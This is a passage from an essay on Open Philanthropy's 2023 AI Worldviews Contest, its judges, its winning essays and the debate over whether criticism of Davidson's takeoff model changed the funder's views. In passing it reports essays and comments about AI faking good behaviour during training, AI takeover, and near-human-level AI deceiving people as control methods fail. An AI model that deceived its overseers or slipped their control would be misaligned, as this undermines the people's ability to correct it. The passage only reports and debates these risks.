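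Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also gave Davidson feedback, defended the funder's reports in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the same thread. He hadn't simply agreed with them, but he saw them as earnest attempts to work out what was true and to open the reasoning to challenge. Yudkowsky accepted that the people involved were earnest, but complained that they hadn't realised how hard it is to keep beliefs about AI from drifting towards what funders and friends like to hear. Asking hostile readers for comments partly helps prevent this, and Davidson had asked Yudkowsky for his.

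### Davidson and his public critics

After publication, Davidson continued to help people who disagreed with him. The critic who found the fault in the model's code wrote a post explaining why they didn't put much weight on the model, and thanked Davidson for substantially improving the post. Kannegieter presented his five arguments for a later AGI date to Davidson. Davidson encouraged him to publish them, then answered them in the comments.

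Davidson conceded several points to Kannegieter, including that his own assumptions about economic output were unrealistic. These concessions do not appear to have changed the public version of the model. Its default settings gave 2040 for full automation when Kannegieter used it in 2023 and still did when Crox used it in 2025. All five of Kannegieter's arguments pointed to a later date, so adopting them should have changed the result.

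One commenter on the draft told the funder that its timelines seemed to him two to three times as long as the typical AI safety researcher's. He wanted it to find out why, and in the meantime to spend part of its budget on the assumption that the researchers were right. The closest thing to this in the funder's later accounts is the team that Zabel set up in 2025 to plan for transformative AI within a few years. Nothing connects that team to the comment, and two years of progress in AI are a simpler explanation.

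### A contest inherited from FTX

The essay contest began at another charitable funder, the FTX-backed Future Fund, which had offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. After FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned, Jason Schukraft of Open Philanthropy announced on 21 November 2022 that the organization would hold its own contest (Schukraft, 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

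The prizes were much smaller, at $225,000 for six essays. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, hoped that they would encourage people who had already started work for the FTX competition to publish it. Entrants had until the end of May to answer one of two questions:

1. What is the probability that AGI is developed by 1 January 2043?
2. If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

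Neither question is about takeoff speed, although an entrant could use it as part of an argument about either.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees from its global health and longtermist teams. The funder kept their names secret so that nobody could write for a particular judge. Two-thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts. David Thorstad, commenting on the announcement, argued that a panel of outside experts would be more likely to find the truth and less prone to groupthink. Schukraft replied that the funder had considered outside judges but wanted essays that would change its own thinking, and outsiders would find it harder to tell which essays would do that. He shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that staff might fail to recognise an excellent point from someone with a very different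 worldview.

Using the funder's own staff as judges made the contest a better test of whether critics could change the funder's mind. It also produced a rare set of figures, the judges' estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043, which ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Half of Davidson's simulated runs reached full automation by early 2043, so even the highest estimate was slightly below the model's, and some were far below it. Karnofsky's estimates from 2021 imply roughly 20% by 2043, in the lower half of the judges' range. The contest defined AGI a little differently from Davidson, and some judges may not have worked on AI grants. Still, six weeks after the draft came out, these staff had not adopted its dates.

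### What won

The contest drew 135 entries, and Open Philanthropy named the winners on 29 September 2023. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists them as follows:

| Prize | Winner | Subject or claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Markets don't expect transformative AI in the next 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Evolution is no evidence that AI will make a sudden leap |
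| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI that fakes good behaviour in training is under 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | What similar cases suggest about the chance of an AI catastrophe or takeover |
| $25,000 | Cohen | AI that learns by imitation is probably existentially safe |
| $25,000 | Bates | How uncertainty about each step affects the estimated risk |

Only the first essay is about when AI will arrive. It compares forecasts of transformative AI with interest rates. People who expect to be very rich soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers should have to offer them higher rates. If rates are low, either investors don't expect such AI or something else is holding rates down. Daniel Eth, who later wrote with Davidson about a software intelligence explosion, thought it was already obvious that investors weren't expecting AGI, and that whether they were right was a separate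 question. Ted Sanders, another entrant, replied that people with a lot of money at stake had strong reasons to be right, so their opinion was at least some evidence. In the 2025 thread, a commenter noted that advisers to the funder had since earned unusually high returns by betting that AI would progress faster than markets expected.

Bates's essay shows how much a forecast can depend on the way people combine estimates. It used the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. If one person gives a 50% chance of catastrophe and another gives 1%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to about 9%. One reader thought the ordinary average was right and put it at 9.7% for Bates's data, which is within the judges' range of 5% to 50%. Jaime Sevilla, who helped code Davidson's model, defended the geometric mean but thought the essay wrongly treated the steps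 towards a catastrophe as independent.

Pope's essay was the only winner that directly concerned takeoff. The "sharp left turn" in its title is a hypothetical moment when AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods for controlling it stop working. Pope argued that humans advanced far beyond other apes once they could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next, and that no similar gain is available to AI developers. He also considered two other ways AI might suddenly improve, and argued that people could manage both.

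This directly challenges the argument that led Davidson to double his estimate of a sudden jump. If Pope is right, the estimate should go back from 6% to 3%, a small change to the forecast. A commenter, Max H, objected that even modest, gradual improvement could be dangerous in AI already near human level, because such AI might be able to deceive people. So even if Pope is right about takeoff, AI may not be much safer.

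Some entries that didn't win were closer to Davidson's subject. Marius Hobbhahn, another of his 27 readers, gave reasons to expect AGI sooner than Bio Anchors had forecast. Matt Beard criticized Davidson for trying to work out the future by contemplating limited data, and thought he should have relied more on observation.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which forecasters and experts debated existential risks. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The tournament's superforecasters were the ones who had expected training runs to stay so cheap.

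### Did all the money go one way?

During the 2025 dispute, Yudkowsky said that the funder had predictably given all the contest money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, when in fact timelines were shorter and the risk was higher. In his view, a cautious institution likes to look daring while keeping its opinions moderate, so it welcomes criticism that calls it too extreme. He suspected that the superforecasters had also sensed which kind of disagreement the funder wanted.

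He was largely right about which way the prizes went. Freitas-Groff's title doesn't indicate a direction, but Schukraft described the winners as more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, and the superforecasters were more sceptical still. Schukraft thought this unsurprising in a contest for the best challenges to the funder's worldview. That explanation is incomplete, because predicting AGI much sooner than the judges expected would also have challenged them, as Hobbhahn's entry shows.

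The motive is harder to establish. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy wouldn't have held the contest if FTX hadn't started one and then collapsed, and that his impression was that its staff "weren't excited about the resulting entries". He added that one could just as easily claim the opposite, that an insecure funder rewards extreme forecasts because they make its own look reasonable. The superforecasters should have predicted faster progress if they had wanted to please the funder, because its staff expected much more of AI than they did. Yudkowsky accepted that the superforecasters might simply have been bad at forecasting AI.

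The reply about FTX explains why the contest existed but not how the judges chose. To test Yudkowsky's suspicion, one would need to know how many of the 135 entries argued for earlier AGI or higher risk, and how good those entries were. If almost all the strong entries were sceptical, any fair panel would have chosen sceptics as winners.

The judges' choices are also weak evidence of their own beliefs. They didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, and they sometimes liked an essay because it clearly stated a conclusion they rejected. When a reader asked how the contest had changed the funder's views, Schukraft answered that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the judges. Other readers still took the prizes as a sign of the funder's opinion. One of them, commenting on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews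 Contest*, was upset that the funder seemed to be "updating away from the problem being urgent" at the worst possible time.

### Objections one way, opinions the other

Over the next three years, the funder's stated views moved in the opposite direction from the essays it had rewarded and from Kannegieter's arguments for a later date. Its leaders came to expect transformative AI sooner and spent much more on making it safe. Such objections may have slowed the change. Berger kept half-expecting progress to slow down, but he has never attributed that expectation to Kannegieter, the prize essays or the tournament.

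The funder eventually moved in the direction urged by the critics who had wanted it to hurry. Karnofsky later said that Kokotajlo had been more correct than he was, and Berger said the same of people with short timelines in general. But both were looking back after AI had improved faster than they expected. They were acknowledging that the critics' forecasts had held up better, not that the critics' arguments had persuaded them at the time. No public statement by the funder connects any objection to Davidson's model with a grant or a change in its budget.

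Even the funder may have had no good way to measure such an effect. In answers to prospective job applicants, Schukraft wrote that his team might start regularly surveying senior staff on important questions. The judges' estimates from March 2023 could have served as a baseline, but the announcement of the winners didn't include new estimates. When a reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's probabilities, or whether the contest had been less useful than the funder had hoped, Schukraft didn't answer in the thread.
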